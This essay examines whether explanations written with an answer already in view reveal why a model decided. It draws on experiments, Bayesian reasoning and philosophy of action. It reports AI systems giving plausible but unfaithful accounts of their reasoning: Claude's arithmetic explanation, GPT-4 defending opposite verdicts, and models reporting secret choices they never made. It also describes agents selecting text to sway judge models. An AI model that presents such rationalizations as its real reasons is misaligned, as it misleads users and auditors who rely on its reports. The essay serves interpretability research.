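# Answer-conditioned explanations: can reasoning built from its conclusion show why a decision was made?

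## What is an answer-conditioned explanation?

An answer-conditioned explanation is one that a person or program writes, selects or scores with a candidate answer already available. For example, a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, might read a hotel review and have to choose between (A) truthful and (B) deceptive. It picks B, and when the user asks why, it replies that the reviewer gives a lot of praise but mentions nothing specific about the room. That may be a good argument for B, but it may not tell the user what made the model pick B, because the model wrote it with "B" already in the conversation.

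If the model had picked A, it could probably have defended that too. In *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness*, Zhao and Daumé (2025) show OpenAI's GPT-4 justifying both verdicts on a hotel review, citing the review's very positive language as evidence each time. Each justification looks reasonable on its own. But an observation that is equally probable under two rival hypotheses has a likelihood ratio of one, so it gives no reason to prefer either.

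People treat such text as a record of how a model decided. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) reports that about a quarter of the papers it reviewed use chain of thought, the step-by-step text a model usually writes before its answer, to interpret the model. It is unresolved whether this use is justified, and Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes the science of AI reasoning as "far from settled".

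Let Q be the question, R the reasoning or explanation, and A the answer. A model that reasons forward draws R from P(R | Q), the probability of a piece of reasoning given the question alone, and then draws A from P(A | Q, R). A model that answers first draws A from P(A | Q) and then R from P(R | Q, A), so the answer is an input to the explanation.

Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018), in *e-SNLI*, built both arrangements for a task in which a network reads two sentences and decides whether one implies the other, contradicts it, or does neither. Their PredictAndExplain network chose a label, wrote it as the first word of the explanation, and then wrote the rest. Their ExplainThenPredict system wrote the explanation first, and a separate network chose the label from the explanation alone. Later researchers mostly call these arrangements "predict-then-explain" and "explain-then-predict".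 Explaining first gave accuracy about two points lower (81.71% against 83.96%) but more correct explanations in a hand-graded sample (64.27% against 34.68%). The order alone can't explain these differences, because the researchers had tuned one system for its labels and the other for its explanations.

The crowd workers who wrote that dataset's explanations could see the correct label, so even ExplainThenPredict was trained on explanations from people who already knew the answer. A network given only an explanation could recover the label 96.83% of the time. An explanation can reflect an answer even when no answer comes before it in the text.

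Having A in view can change the explanation a model writes. Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, gave four language models 250 small puzzles of the type "who hangs out with a student?" and asked for the explanation either before or after the answer. With the answer first, all four models wrote explanations that fitted their answers more often but matched the facts of the puzzle less often. For InstructGPT, another OpenAI model, the share of explanations that fitted the answer rose from 64.8% to 95.2%, while the share that were factually accurate fell from 72.8% to 51.6%. On a harder reading-comprehension set, putting the answer first lowered both measures for InstructGPT. These models date from 2022, and the exact figures won't carry over to current ones.

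### Correct, plausible, faithful

Correctness is a property of the answer, which is right or wrong about whether the review is fake. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urged other researchers to distinguish two properties of the explanation, plausibility and faithfulness. Plausibility is the degree to which an explanation convinces a reader, whatever caused the answer. Faithfulness is the degree to which it reports what caused the answer.

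Any one of the three can hold without the others. Suppose the model really picked B because the reviewer typed two spaces after every full stop, a habit common among the fake reviews in its training data.

- The review is a fake, and the model explains its verdict with "the review mentions a hotel". The answer is correct. The explanation persuades nobody and has nothing to do with the cause.
- The review is genuine, and the model explains that the writer gives no details of the room. That is plausible, but the answer is wrong and the missing details played no part in it.
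- The review is genuine, and the model explains that there are two spaces after every full stop. The answer is wrong and the reason sounds absurd, yet it is exactly what happened.

The double-space example is made up, but the same thing happens in real classifiers. Camburu and colleagues recall one that distinguished texts about Christianity from texts about atheism with 94% accuracy, partly by relying on words in the message headers such as "Posting" and "Host". A faithful explanation of its decisions would have cited these words and looked silly, but its developers would have badly wanted to see it.

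People are most easily misled when a correct answer comes with a plausible but unfaithful explanation. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes an example from the company's own model, Claude. Researchers looked inside the model as it added 36 and 59 and found two parallel computations, one estimating the sum and the other working out its last digit. When asked how it got 95, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. This explanation supports the answer but describes a different calculation from the one the researchers found.

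Jacovi and Goldberg think even a careful reader can't judge whether an explanation matches a model's workings, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so wouldn't need the explanation. That seems right about confirming that an explanation is faithful, but a reader can sometimes show that it isn't, for instance when it describes using a tool that the model doesn't have. An explanation can also help people make better decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted words and would make better decisions, while learning nothing about how the system decides.

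How much is at stake depends on how the explanation is used. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasons. They also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees, because any explanation short enough to read leaves out most of the computation. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, uses the same two terms and cautions that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so every test of faithfulness relies on a proxy, and the proxies don't always agree.

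Rationalization, in the strict sense, is reasoning built to support an answer already fixed on other grounds. It can still be a sound argument for a correct answer. Research on language processing often uses the word much more loosely. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei and colleagues, 2016) defines a rationale as a short piece of the input that suffices for the prediction. The survey *Rationalization for Explainable NLP* (2023) applies "rationalization" both to extracting such pieces and to writing new sentences in support of a prediction, and neither paper's usage implies that the answer came first.

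### One token at a time

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes all the text so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The surrounding program picks one of them, either the most probable or by a weighted draw, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the slightly longer text. The probability of a whole explanation is therefore a product of many small steps:

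P(R | Q, A) = P(r₁ | Q, A) × P(r₂ | Q, A, r₁) × … × P(rₙ | Q, A, r₁, …, rₙ₋₁)

where r₁ to rₙ are the tokens of the explanation.

Each token can influence only the tokens that come after it, so an explanation that a model writes after its answer cannot have influenced that answer. (Ye and Durrett add that sample explanations in the prompt still can, since the model reads those before it answers.) The model also runs a large internal computation before each token, and the reader sees only the token. As Lyu (2024) points out in *Faithful and Useful Explanations by Large Language Models*, nothing in this procedure forces the final answer to come from the mechanism that the explanation describes.

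The order of the words also doesn't have to match the order of the causes. Anthropic's researchers gave Claude a line of verse ending in "grab it" and examined the model's internal activity before it began the next line. The concept "rabbit" was already active, and the next line ended in "rabbit". Suppressing the concept led Claude to end the line in "habit" instead, and inserting "green" led it to end the line in "green". A plan for the last word had therefore helped to cause the words before it. Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, but the interventions changed the verse, which is better evidence than observing internal activity alone.

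### Four causal orders

Suppose, then, that a transcript contains some reasoning and an answer that agrees with it. At least four histories could lie behind it.

- **Reasoning causes answer** (Q → R → A). The model works through the review, and its verdict depends on what it wrote along the way.
- **Answer causes reasoning** (Q → A → R). The verdict comes first and the model writes something to go with it.
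- **A common internal state causes both.** Something inside the model, say a strong lean towards B because of those double spaces, produces the reasoning and the verdict alike. If that state settles the verdict before the reasoning starts, the answer is pre-committed.
- **Rival cases cause the choice.** The system writes a case for A and a case for B, and a comparison of the two decides. Each case has its answer in view from the start, yet together they bring about the decision.

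Agreement between the reasoning R and the answer A doesn't show whether the reasoning led to the answer or was built from it. For a question Q, P(R | Q) × P(A | Q, R) and P(A | Q) × P(R | Q, A) are two ways of writing the same joint probability, so any set of transcripts fits both. To tell them apart, someone has to change either the reasoning or the answer and see whether the other changes.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, tested what GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers depend on by changing its reasoning and its instructions separately. First they kept the instruction fixed and replaced numbers in the model's reasoning with random digits. Then they kept the reasoning fixed and added a wrong suggestion to the instruction ("I think the correct answer is…"). On school-level word problems, the random digits cut accuracy from 74.2% to 1.8%, while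 the wrong suggestion had no effect. On long additions, the random digits barely changed accuracy (78.2% to 76.4%), but the wrong suggestion cut it to 22.8%. Bao and colleagues conclude that in cases like the additions, the model may be explaining a "latent belief" about the answer instead of reasoning its way there.

*Correlation or Causation* (Fu, Bao and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, covers newer models. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model trained by rewarding answers that a program can check, depended on its written steps to a statistically significant extent in all six tasks with reported results, but the size of the effect varied. Corrupting those steps cut its accuracy from 99.6% to 27.8% on addition, but only from 80.7% to 74.0% on a set of logic questions. The causal order evidently varies with the model and the task, so a result for one pairing is weak evidence about another. The "latent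 belief" is also an interpretation, since the experiments altered text and did not examine the model's internals.

The online post *Post hoc reasoning in chain of thought* relays an argument by the blogger nostalgebraist that the order Q → R → A is neither necessary nor sufficient for faithfulness. It isn't sufficient because the written steps might influence the answer in a way that their words don't mention. It isn't necessary because a model could, in principle, settle on an answer internally and then report accurately how it got there, so an explanation that comes after the answer could still be faithful.

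### Five setups

AI systems combine answers and explanations in five main ways. These ways differ in which part of the system receives the answer, whose answer it is, and whether the explanation can still change the outcome.

| Setup | Which part sees the answer | Whose answer it is | Can the explanation still affect the final decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A case for every answer | The generator, one candidate at a time | Each option in turn; the system has not chosen yet | Yes, if a later step compares the cases and chooses |
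| A selector that knows the answer | The part that picks words or passages from the input | The correct label, a predicted label, or one that the designer assigns | Yes, if the part that decides reads only the selection; no, if the selection merely illustrates a finished decision |
| Verifier reranking | The verifier, a model that scores answers together with their reasoning | Candidates that a generator has proposed | Yes: the scores determine which candidate the system returns |
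| Answer first, explanation second | The model that writes the explanation | The system's own answer, already given | No, unless a later step reads the explanation and revises or withholds the answer |
| Reasoning generated from a known answer, for training | The generator, while it produces training examples | The correct answer, from a dataset or a person | Not for that example; it can shape later decisions by changing the model |

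The selector row covers several related designs. In the version by Lei and colleagues, one network picks an excerpt and another predicts from it. *Advancing Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2024) describes a later three-part version that can also retrieve excerpts for counterfactual labels, meaning the words in a text that would best support an incorrect label. Cases for every answer work similarly, but with newly written text. The review *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021) counts it as a merit that such label-specific explanations allow a further check on whether each one really interprets its label.

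When the answer comes from a dataset, the model may never have chosen it, in which case the explanation has no model decision to be faithful to. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against judging faithfulness by the correct labels, because an explanation method has to work for a model's mistakes as well as its successes.

The last column depends on the whole system, because the same text can affect the output of one system but not another. In Ye and Durrett's puzzles, when InstructGPT gave its answer first, the explanation that followed could not affect that answer. But in 89.6% of cases, either the answer was right and the explanation factual, or the answer was wrong and the explanation unfactual. The researchers used automatic estimates of the explanations' reliability to adjust the model's predictions, which improved accuracy. The explanations thus had some influence on the system's final answers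 because they provided evidence of whether the model's original answers were right. They could provide this evidence without revealing why the model had given those answers.

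## What would make an explanation evidence about why a decision was made?

An explanation is evidence that a particular factor caused a decision only if the explanation was more probable with that factor as the cause than with another. Call the explanation E, the factor F and a rival factor G. How strongly E supports F over G depends on both P(E | F caused the answer) and P(E | G caused the answer). If an explainer names F nine times out of ten whether F or G was the cause, then its naming F is not evidence for F over G.

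The formula is Bayes' rule in its odds form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

P(F | E) / P(G | E) = P(F) / P(G) × P(E | F) / P(E | G)

P(F) is the probability that F caused the answer. The prior odds are how much more probable F was than G before anyone read the explanation.

### A rejected applicant

Suppose a model rejects a job applicant either because a certificate is missing or because of the applicant's postcode. The certificate is missing in both cases, so an explanation can truthfully mention that whichever factor caused the rejection. Before reading the explanation, an auditor thinks the two causes are equally probable, which is odds of 1:1. The explanation then cites the missing certificate.

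Suppose an auditor starts with 1:1 odds on whether the certificate or the postcode caused the decision. If the explainer cites the certificate 90% of the time whichever was the cause, the likelihood ratio is one, so the odds stay at 1:1 and the auditor learns nothing about the cause. If it cites the certificate 90% of the time when the certificate was the cause but only 30% of the time when the postcode was, the ratio is three. A citation of the certificate then moves the odds to 3:1, a 75% probability that the certificate was the cause.

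The two explainers can produce the same sentence, but they differ in what they would have written about other decisions, and a reader can't see that difference in the text. To find the 90% and 30% figures, researchers need sets of decisions whose causes are already known, and they have built some for this purpose.

An explanation from the second explainer is also informative when it leaves the certificate out. This explainer omits the certificate 10% of the time when the certificate was the cause and 70% of the time when the postcode was, so an omission lowers the odds that the certificate was the cause to 1:7, a probability of 12.5%.

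The prior matters as much as the ratio. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Introduction to Bayes' rule* (2016) describes a medical test with the same two percentages, which comes back positive for 90% of sick patients and 30% of healthy ones. If there is one sick patient for every four healthy ones, the odds that a patient who tests positive is sick are 3:4, so the patient is still more likely to be healthy. Similarly, an auditor with good grounds to suspect the postcode, say at odds of four to one, should still suspect it after reading about the certificate, though less strongly.

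A ratio also compares an explanation only with the rival used to calculate it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, the idea that evidence supports a hypothesis by undermining its competitors is central to the Bayesian account of evidence. In the example, a ratio of three is evidence against the postcode, but it has no bearing on a gap in the applicant's employment history, which the auditor never considered. Under the British government's guidance *Forensic science activities*, examiners should weigh their findings against at least one pair of mutually exclusive propositions, typically the prosecution's and the defence's. Such a pair is harder to write for a hiring model, because the certificate and the postcode could both have contributed. A clearer pair would be "the model would have accepted this applicant with the certificate" and "it would have rejected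 the applicant anyway".

### The same text on a different question

Suppose a program receives a maths problem and a proposed answer, and searches for a derivation that leads from the problem to the answer. It finds an apparently sound derivation for 80% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. (The derivations of wrong answers contain flaws that the program missed.) The program is therefore eight times as likely to find a derivation for a right answer as for a wrong one. If the answer initially had a 50% chance of being right, finding a derivation raises that chance to about 89%, so the derivation is strong evidence by most standards.

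The derivation may still not be evidence of where the answer came from. The model that proposed the answer may have worked it out or remembered it from its training data. The search program receives only the problem and the answer, so if the answer is right, it finds a derivation 80% of the time in either case, and the likelihood ratio between the two explanations is one.

A derivation can be indirect evidence that a model worked out its answer, but only because worked-out answers are more likely to be correct. Suppose the answers a model works out are right 90% of the time and its guesses are right 50% of the time. The program will then find derivations for 73% of the worked-out answers and 45% of the guesses, a ratio of about 1.6 in favour of working out. An auditor who already has the answer key learns nothing more from the derivation about whether the model worked out its answer or guessed.

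Forensic scientists have a similar pair of questions. In *European guideline for evaluative reporting in forensic science* (2015), the Netherlands Forensic Institute distinguishes the source level (who or what left a trace) from the activity level (what somebody was doing when the trace got there). Experts mostly reported on the source, while lawyers also wanted to know about the activity. DNA on a door handle might point overwhelmingly to the suspect, yet be about as probable if the suspect had visited for tea as if the suspect had broken in. Similarly, the eight-to-one figure in the derivation is sound, but it is evidence about whether the answer is right, not about why the decision was made.

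### What a reader can learn from an advocate

Yudkowsky's essay *The Bottom Line* (2007) describes someone who argues for a conclusion already chosen. Two sealed boxes are up for auction, and one contains a diamond. Signs on the boxes give weak hints about which one; for instance, blue stamps are more common on boxes with diamonds. A "clever arguer" offers to argue for whichever owner pays more, and the owner of box B outbids the other. The arguer writes "And therefore, box B contains the diamond!" at the bottom of a sheet of paper, then fills the space above with every sign that favours B and none that favour A. A curious inquirer lists the signs on both boxes before estimating an 85% chance that box B contains the diamond.

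Yudkowsky argues that a written conclusion is evidence only about whatever determined it. Different signs on the boxes would have changed the number the inquirer wrote, but only different bids could have changed the arguer's conclusion. The arguer wrote "box B" because B's owner paid more, and the payment appears nowhere on the sheet. Everything on the sheet can be true, and can even favour box B, without being the reason the arguer chose that side.

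Many real authors fall between the two. A commenter under the essay imagines someone who starts with 65 as a tentative answer, argues towards it, and revises it to 55 along the way, when an unbiased analysis would have given 45. Both the evidence and the initial answer influence the final figure.

The follow-up, *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, considers the harder problem of what to believe when the arguer says only true things and nobody else can see the boxes. Ignoring true statements seems wrong, but so does letting the arguer lead the listener to any conclusion. Yudkowsky answers that the listener has learned both the fact and that this speaker chose to report it, and has to take account of both.

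The essay's example is a coin that lands heads either two thirds or one third of the time, with both equally likely at first. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the 4th, 6th and 9th flips were heads. Yudkowsky says the probability that the coin favours heads could now be "almost anything", depending on how the person chose which flips to report.

| How the speaker chose what to report | Likelihood ratio for a heads-biased coin | Probability that the coin favours heads |
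|---|---|---|
| Picked flips 4, 6 and 9 in advance and reported whatever they showed | 8 | 89% |
| Reports three heads, picked at random, whenever there are at least three | about 1.4 | 59% |
| Reports every head and no tails | 1/16 | 6% |

Under the last rule, the speaker's silence about the other seven flips means they were all tails. The report is identical and true in every row.

The auditor can check the rejected applicant's file and see that the certificate is missing, so the explanation adds only that the explainer picked this fact out of everything in the file. That choice is highly informative about the decision if the explainer mentions whatever would have changed it, but not if the explainer mentions whatever most respectably supports a rejection, because it would then have picked the certificate whatever the cause.

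An argument from an interested party can still be evidence, just as a blue stamp on box B is still evidence for box B. Yudkowsky warns in both essays against routinely dismissing unwelcome evidence because it was filtered. Filtering matters most to someone hearing one side of an unfamiliar question, and much less to someone who already knows the other side's best points.

An advocate's case can still be some evidence for its claim. In *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero* (2023), the blogger dkl9 points out that a convincing argument takes effort to make, and that for many false claims an advocate with ordinary resources can't make one. Several commenters under Yudkowsky's follow-up add that if a capable advocate, free to use any favourable fact, makes only a weak case, that counts against the claim.

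Suppose an advocate for box B can find at least five good signs 60% of the time when the diamond is in B, and 20% of the time when it isn't. Starting from even odds, five good signs raise the odds for B to 3:1. Fewer than five lower them to 1:2, or 33%, even though every sign the advocate reported points towards B. In the comments, Yudkowsky says the listener's estimate should start at 50%, rise with each point the advocate makes, and drop sharply when the advocate stops, because the listener then knows there is no more to come. The estimate should drop only if the advocate was free to continue. If lightning strikes the advocate dead after the opening sentence, as another commenter supposes, the listener should stay near 50%. Much the same applies to an explainer with room for only one sentence, so the absence of further reasons shows little.

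How much a failure tells the listener depends on the gap between the 60% and the 20%. There is no gap if the advocate can produce five impressive signs for either box, or is too clumsy to produce them for either. GPT-4 looks like the first kind of advocate, because it gave matching defences of both verdicts on a hotel review. dkl9 would partly blame the audience, since people who often find arguments for false claims convincing are "convinced by the wrong things". Stricter readers, or a program that checks each step, could restore the gap. The advocate's case would then be evidence about where the diamond is, but still not about who paid the advocate.

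### Having a reason and acting for it

Philosophers met the same problem in explaining what people do. "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), the first essay in Donald Davidson's *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), describes a reason for an action as a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind, together with a belief that this action is of that kind. Davidson argues that someone can have a reason for an action and perform it, "and yet this reason not be the reason why he did it". For example, a man may want to lose weight and believe that exercise will help, but go to the gym to see a friend. On Davidson's account, his wish to lose weight is the reason why he exercised only if it caused him to exercise.

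When the paper appeared, most philosophers of action rejected the idea that reasons are causes. *On an imaginary dialogue between a causalist and an anti-causalist* credits it with ending that consensus. The rival view was that a reason explains an action by showing how it fits into a familiar pattern. Davidson replies with the case of a driver who comes up to a turn, knows that he ought to signal, knows that raising his arm is the way to do it, and raises his arm. The pattern is complete, but it shows only that he had a reason to raise his arm. He might have been waving to someone. (Confusingly, Davidson's word for explaining an action by the agent's actual reason is "rationalization", which is close to the reverse of its strict sense.)

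The difference between supporting a decision and explaining it matters most when the available reason is a good one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* gives the example of a government that taxes sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a good reason for it, but the real motive may be that people in the government have money in a low-sugar drinks company. If so, a minister who cites child obesity supports the tax without explaining why the government introduced it.

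People can be wrong about their own reasons. In Davidson's example, someone poisons Charles, wanting both to spare him pain and to get him out of the way, and may be mistaken about which desire was the motive. Davidson thinks such mistakes are rare, and that people usually know their reasons without needing evidence or observation. A listener may therefore start with some trust in a person's account. We have no equivalent right to start by trusting a language model's explanations, so their likelihood ratio has to be established case by case.

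Davidson's claim is about what it is to act for a reason, and it doesn't tell us how to find out which reason someone acted for. Hutto (1999) makes this objection in *A cause for concern*, arguing that calling reasons causes doesn't tell us how we determine which reasons we act for. The objection seems fair, so the distinction needs to be paired with something like the likelihood-ratio test.

Causation may also not be enough. Lecture notes by Speaks (2004), on *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, quote a case from Davidson's later work. A climber wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His belief and desire caused the fall, but he didn't drop the man for that reason, or on purpose at all. Similarly, suppose a hiring model penalises short applications, and leaving out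 a certificate makes an application shorter. The missing certificate could then cause a rejection even though the model never treated a certificate as a qualification. An explainer that cites the missing certificate could still pass the test with a high ratio. To rule this out, an auditor would also have to test how the missing certificate led to the rejection, for instance by adding a page of filler in its place.

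### When nothing had settled the choice

In Davidson's account, agents have beliefs and desires before they act. It is disputed whether language models do. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that reasons do not guide the models' outputs and that random variation in those outputs is not choice. By contrast, *Against Coercion* (2026) holds that current models arguably respond to reasons to some extent, and that a weak form of this responsiveness is enough for rational action. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) would call a system an agent to the extent that it adapts its actions as if it had beliefs and goals, but notes that language models may also adapt to arbitrary features of a prompt.

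Davidson's distinction mostly still applies here, whichever of them is right. Saying that the certificate supports rejection is still different from saying that it caused the rejection. Even if the hiring model has no desires, there is an answer to whether it would have accepted the same applicant from a different street. But there may not be a reason behind each answer that an honest explainer could report.

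Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, shows how that assumption can fail. He gave two models with downloadable weights, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, a list of ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". Every run up to that point had the same text and therefore the same internal state, so no run could contain a secret choice that another lacked. When he later asked which option they had chosen, the answers ranged over all ten. When he instead put a particular secret choice into the text beforehand, the models gave it about 99.9% of the probability, so they could evidently keep track of a choice once there was one.

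Shkolnikov uses the term "deferred commitment" for treating a later report of a choice or reason as proof that it already existed. Explanations followed the same pattern as choices. When a random draw had picked the option, the models gave explanations that fitted it. When he had supplied both a choice and a reason in advance, they reported the supplied reason. Because that reason was in the text for the models to repeat, this last result doesn't show that they could report a reason that existed only in their internal computation.

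An answer can have a cause even when it is drawn at random. Suppose the hiring model rejects an applicant 10% of the time with the certificate and 60% of the time without it, and in this run it rejects the applicant without it. The missing certificate made rejection six times as probable, so it is reasonable to call it a cause. But only the random draw explains why this run rejected the applicant when another run on the identical file did not. If the model rejects half of all applicants whatever their files contain, no feature of the file caused the rejection, though the model's explanation will probably still cite one.

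The auditor's list of possible causes should therefore include "nothing in the file settled it", which can change the result considerably. Suppose the certificate, the postcode and pure chance are equally probable at the start. The explainer cites the certificate 90% of the time if the certificate decided the case and 30% of the time if the postcode did. If chance decided it, the explainer also cites the certificate 90% of the time, because it has no cause to report and picks the obvious one. After an explanation that cites the certificate, the certificate and chance each have a probability of 43%, and the postcode has 14%. The same explanation raised the certificate to 75% when the only possible causes were the certificate and the postcode, but it no longer makes the certificate more likely than not.

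A model can also adopt a reason after making the decision it is supposed to explain. In another of his tests, Shkolnikov picked an option at random and left it in the conversation, and the models stuck to it in about 99% of the continuations. A hiring model that has just told one applicant about the missing certificate may similarly apply that rule to the next applicant in the conversation. Its explanation would then be accurate for the second decision but not for the first.

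## What happens when a system builds a case for every possible answer?

A system can also prepare an explanation for every possible answer before it chooses one.

In *NILE*, Kumar and Talukdar (2020) built a system like this for the task that Camburu and colleagues used, labelling each pair of sentences "entailment" (one implies the other), "contradiction" or "neutral". Kumar and Talukdar doubted that explain-then-predict systems give faithful explanations. They argued that the first network must already have identified the correct label in order to explain it. People's explanations also follow recognisable templates for each label, so the second network may only need to recognise the template.

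Their system, also called NILE, works in four steps.

1. Three copies of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, each learn to explain one label. The entailment copy trains only on explanations that people wrote for entailments, and likewise for the other two.
2. Given a new pair of sentences, each copy writes an explanation for its own label, whether or not that label is right.
3. Another network, the processor, reads the explanations together with the two sentences and gives each label a score.
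4. The label with the highest score wins, and the system shows the user the explanation for that label.

In one example, the first sentence is about two men racing on bicycles and the second is about a few people catching fish. The entailment generator produces a strained explanation: "Two men are a few people, and catching fish is a form of competition." The contradiction generator writes that "competing and catching are different actions", and the neutral generator writes that competing in a race doesn't imply catching fish. The correct label is contradiction, though the explanation for neutral is also plausible.

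Kumar and Talukdar tried three processors. "Independent" scores each explanation separately. "Aggregate" also counts evidence against a label, so an absurd case for entailment can support contradiction. "Append" joins the three explanations into one text and can combine them in any way. Explanation-only versions process the explanations without the original sentences.

| System | What the deciding network reads | Test accuracy |
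|---|---|---|
| Direct classifier | The two sentences | 91.5% |
| NILE, Aggregate | The sentences and the explanations | 90.9% |
| NILE, Independent | The sentences and the explanations | 90.7% |
| Explanation-only, Append | The three explanations | 88.1% |
| Explanation-only, Independent | The three explanations, one at a time | 84.1% |
| Explain-then-predict, rebuilt with newer networks | A single explanation | 86.2% |

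The best explanation-only version scores within about three points of the direct classifier, so the three explanations evidently contain most of the information needed to choose a label.

The direct classifier chooses a label from the two sentences and then displays the explanation from the NILE generator for that label. When the two systems agree on a label, their users see identical explanations, even though the explanation was an input to NILE's decision and had no influence on the direct classifier's.

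### How a case built backward can cause a choice

An explanation can't cause a decision that the system has already made. But in NILE, the "contradiction" that the generator works from is only an assignment, which it receives for every pair of sentences. The decision comes later:

assigned labels → a case for each label → comparison → decision

The system might have chosen differently if one of the cases had been different, which is enough to make that case a cause of its choice. In Yudkowsky's auction, money determined which box the clever arguer defended. A buyer who heard an arguer for each box could still choose box B because of what the arguers said.

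Even though the cases come before the decision, the processor might not use them. Kumar and Talukdar tested this by erasing the explanations and, separately, by replacing each one with a random explanation that supported the same label in a different example.

| Processor (all three also read the two sentences) | Explanations intact | Erased | Swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Append | 91.7% | 91.2% | 88.5% |
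| Independent, ordinary training | 91.6% | 33.8% | 88.1% |
| Independent, extra training | 91.3% | 33.8% | 35.3% |

Append lost only half a point when the explanations were removed. It could still predict a label from the two sentences, so although the explanations came before the decision, they hardly affected it. Independent fell to roughly the level of guessing, but its design guarantees that, because without the explanations its input is identical for all three labels.

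With ordinary training, Independent was still right 88.1% of the time when its explanations were swapped for ones about entirely different scenes. Kumar and Talukdar think it had learned to recognise from an explanation's form which label it was for. If so, when given something in the style of an entailment explanation, it only had to judge from the two sentences whether they were an entailment, without using the explanation's content.

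To prevent this, they added training examples that required the processor to score the proper explanation above explanations from elsewhere that supported the same label. After this training, swapping the explanations cut accuracy to 35.3%.

This is good evidence that the retrained processor needs explanations that match its input sentences. It is weaker evidence that the processor uses their reasoning. A processor could check that an explanation mentions bicycles and fish, detect its style, and still classify the sentences without using the explanation's reasoning. Swapped explanations would fail the check for bicycles and fish. A stricter test would keep the bicycles and fish but change the argument. Kumar and Talukdar acknowledge that their fix leaves room for other biases.

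### Finding evidence for the wrong answer

The case for each answer can also consist of quotations. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) presents a method that takes a review and a class, such as "positive", and selects words from the review that support that class, whether or not the class is correct.

The method learns by playing a game with three players for each class. For the positive class, a factual generator selects excerpts from reviews that really are positive. A counterfactual generator selects excerpts from negative reviews and tries to make them look positive. A discriminator reads an excerpt and estimates the probability, d, that it came from the factual generator. Let X be the review, Y its true class, t the class to support, and f(X) and c(X) the excerpts that the factual and counterfactual generators select.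 E stands for an average over reviews. The players' goals are:

- **Discriminator:** maximise P(Y = t) × E[log d(f(X)) | Y = t] + P(Y ≠ t) × E[log(1 − d(c(X))) | Y ≠ t]
- **Factual generator:** maximise E[d(f(X)) | Y = t]
- **Counterfactual generator:** maximise E[d(c(X)) | Y ≠ t]

Both generators are trained to select excerpts that the discriminator will classify as factual, while the discriminator is trained to tell the two generators' excerpts apart. Extra penalties keep the excerpts short and discourage scattered words.

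Suppose the word "crisp" appears in 30% of positive beer reviews and 5% of negative ones, and the two kinds of review are equally common. The factual generator can select "crisp" in 30% of its reviews, but the counterfactual generator can match it in only 5%, because it can't select a word that isn't there. A discriminator given "crisp" should therefore put the probability of a factual excerpt at 30/35, or 86%. Commas appear in nearly every review, so the counterfactual generator can copy any selection of them and the discriminator stays at 50%. This removes the incentive to signal the class through punctuation, as some selectors given the answer do. The factual generator does best by choosing words like "crisp", and the counterfactual generator does best by copying it where it can. Chang and colleagues prove a version of this result for two classes, assuming, unrealistically, that words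 occur independently within each class.

Training requires the true labels, but a new review doesn't have one. Chang and colleagues therefore run the factual generator for every class, treating each in turn as the true one. Their justification is that both generators for a class should learn the same strategy, and that the factual one has had more training on the relevant words.

They tested the method on Amazon book reviews whose writers had listed pros and cons. Of the words it selected for the true class, 68.7% came from the matching list, compared with 55.1% for the method of Lei and colleagues, which makes a single selection. Of the words it selected for the opposite class, 72.2% came from the matching list. In another test, people read excerpts about the appearance of beers and guessed the rating. They guessed the correct rating from 85% of the excerpts selected for the true class and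 the wrong rating from 68% of those selected for the opposite class. Some reviews contained text that could support either rating. One reviewer admired "two inches of frothy light brown head with excellent retention" but complained of a "really light body like water".

The method worked less well when readers also had to identify which aspect of the beer an excerpt described. Excerpts for the opposite class then succeeded 41% of the time for appearance and 13% for aroma, compared with about 17% for random guessing.

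People chose the answers in these experiments, so the excerpts don't explain any decision by the system. They could cause a decision if a classifier used the excerpts for both classes to choose between the classes. Chang and colleagues also suggest applying the method to another model's predictions, but those excerpts would be produced after the decision, so they couldn't have caused it.

In *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models*, Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues (2019) used reading-comprehension exams with three or four possible answers to each question. For each answer, an agent looked for the sentences in the passage that would most raise a judge model's probability of that answer if the judge read them instead of the whole passage. Some agents tested every sentence on the judge, while others learned to predict the result.

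People also took the judge's place, reading one sentence chosen by one agent. With the best agent on the four-answer exam, they chose the agent's answer 74.6% of the time when it was right and 31.1% when it was wrong. Much of that gap existed without the agent's sentence, since people who saw no sentence chose the right answer 52.5% of the time and any given wrong answer 15.8%. The sentence added 22 percentage points for right answers and 15 for wrong ones.

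A model can be much easier to convince. In one example, the judge model had to decide whether two speakers were discussing computers in the future, people's imagination, or possible changes in the future. For each answer, an agent found a sentence that made the judge more than 99% confident in it. Someone who saw only one of these sentences and the judge's verdict would not know that a different sentence could easily have changed the verdict.

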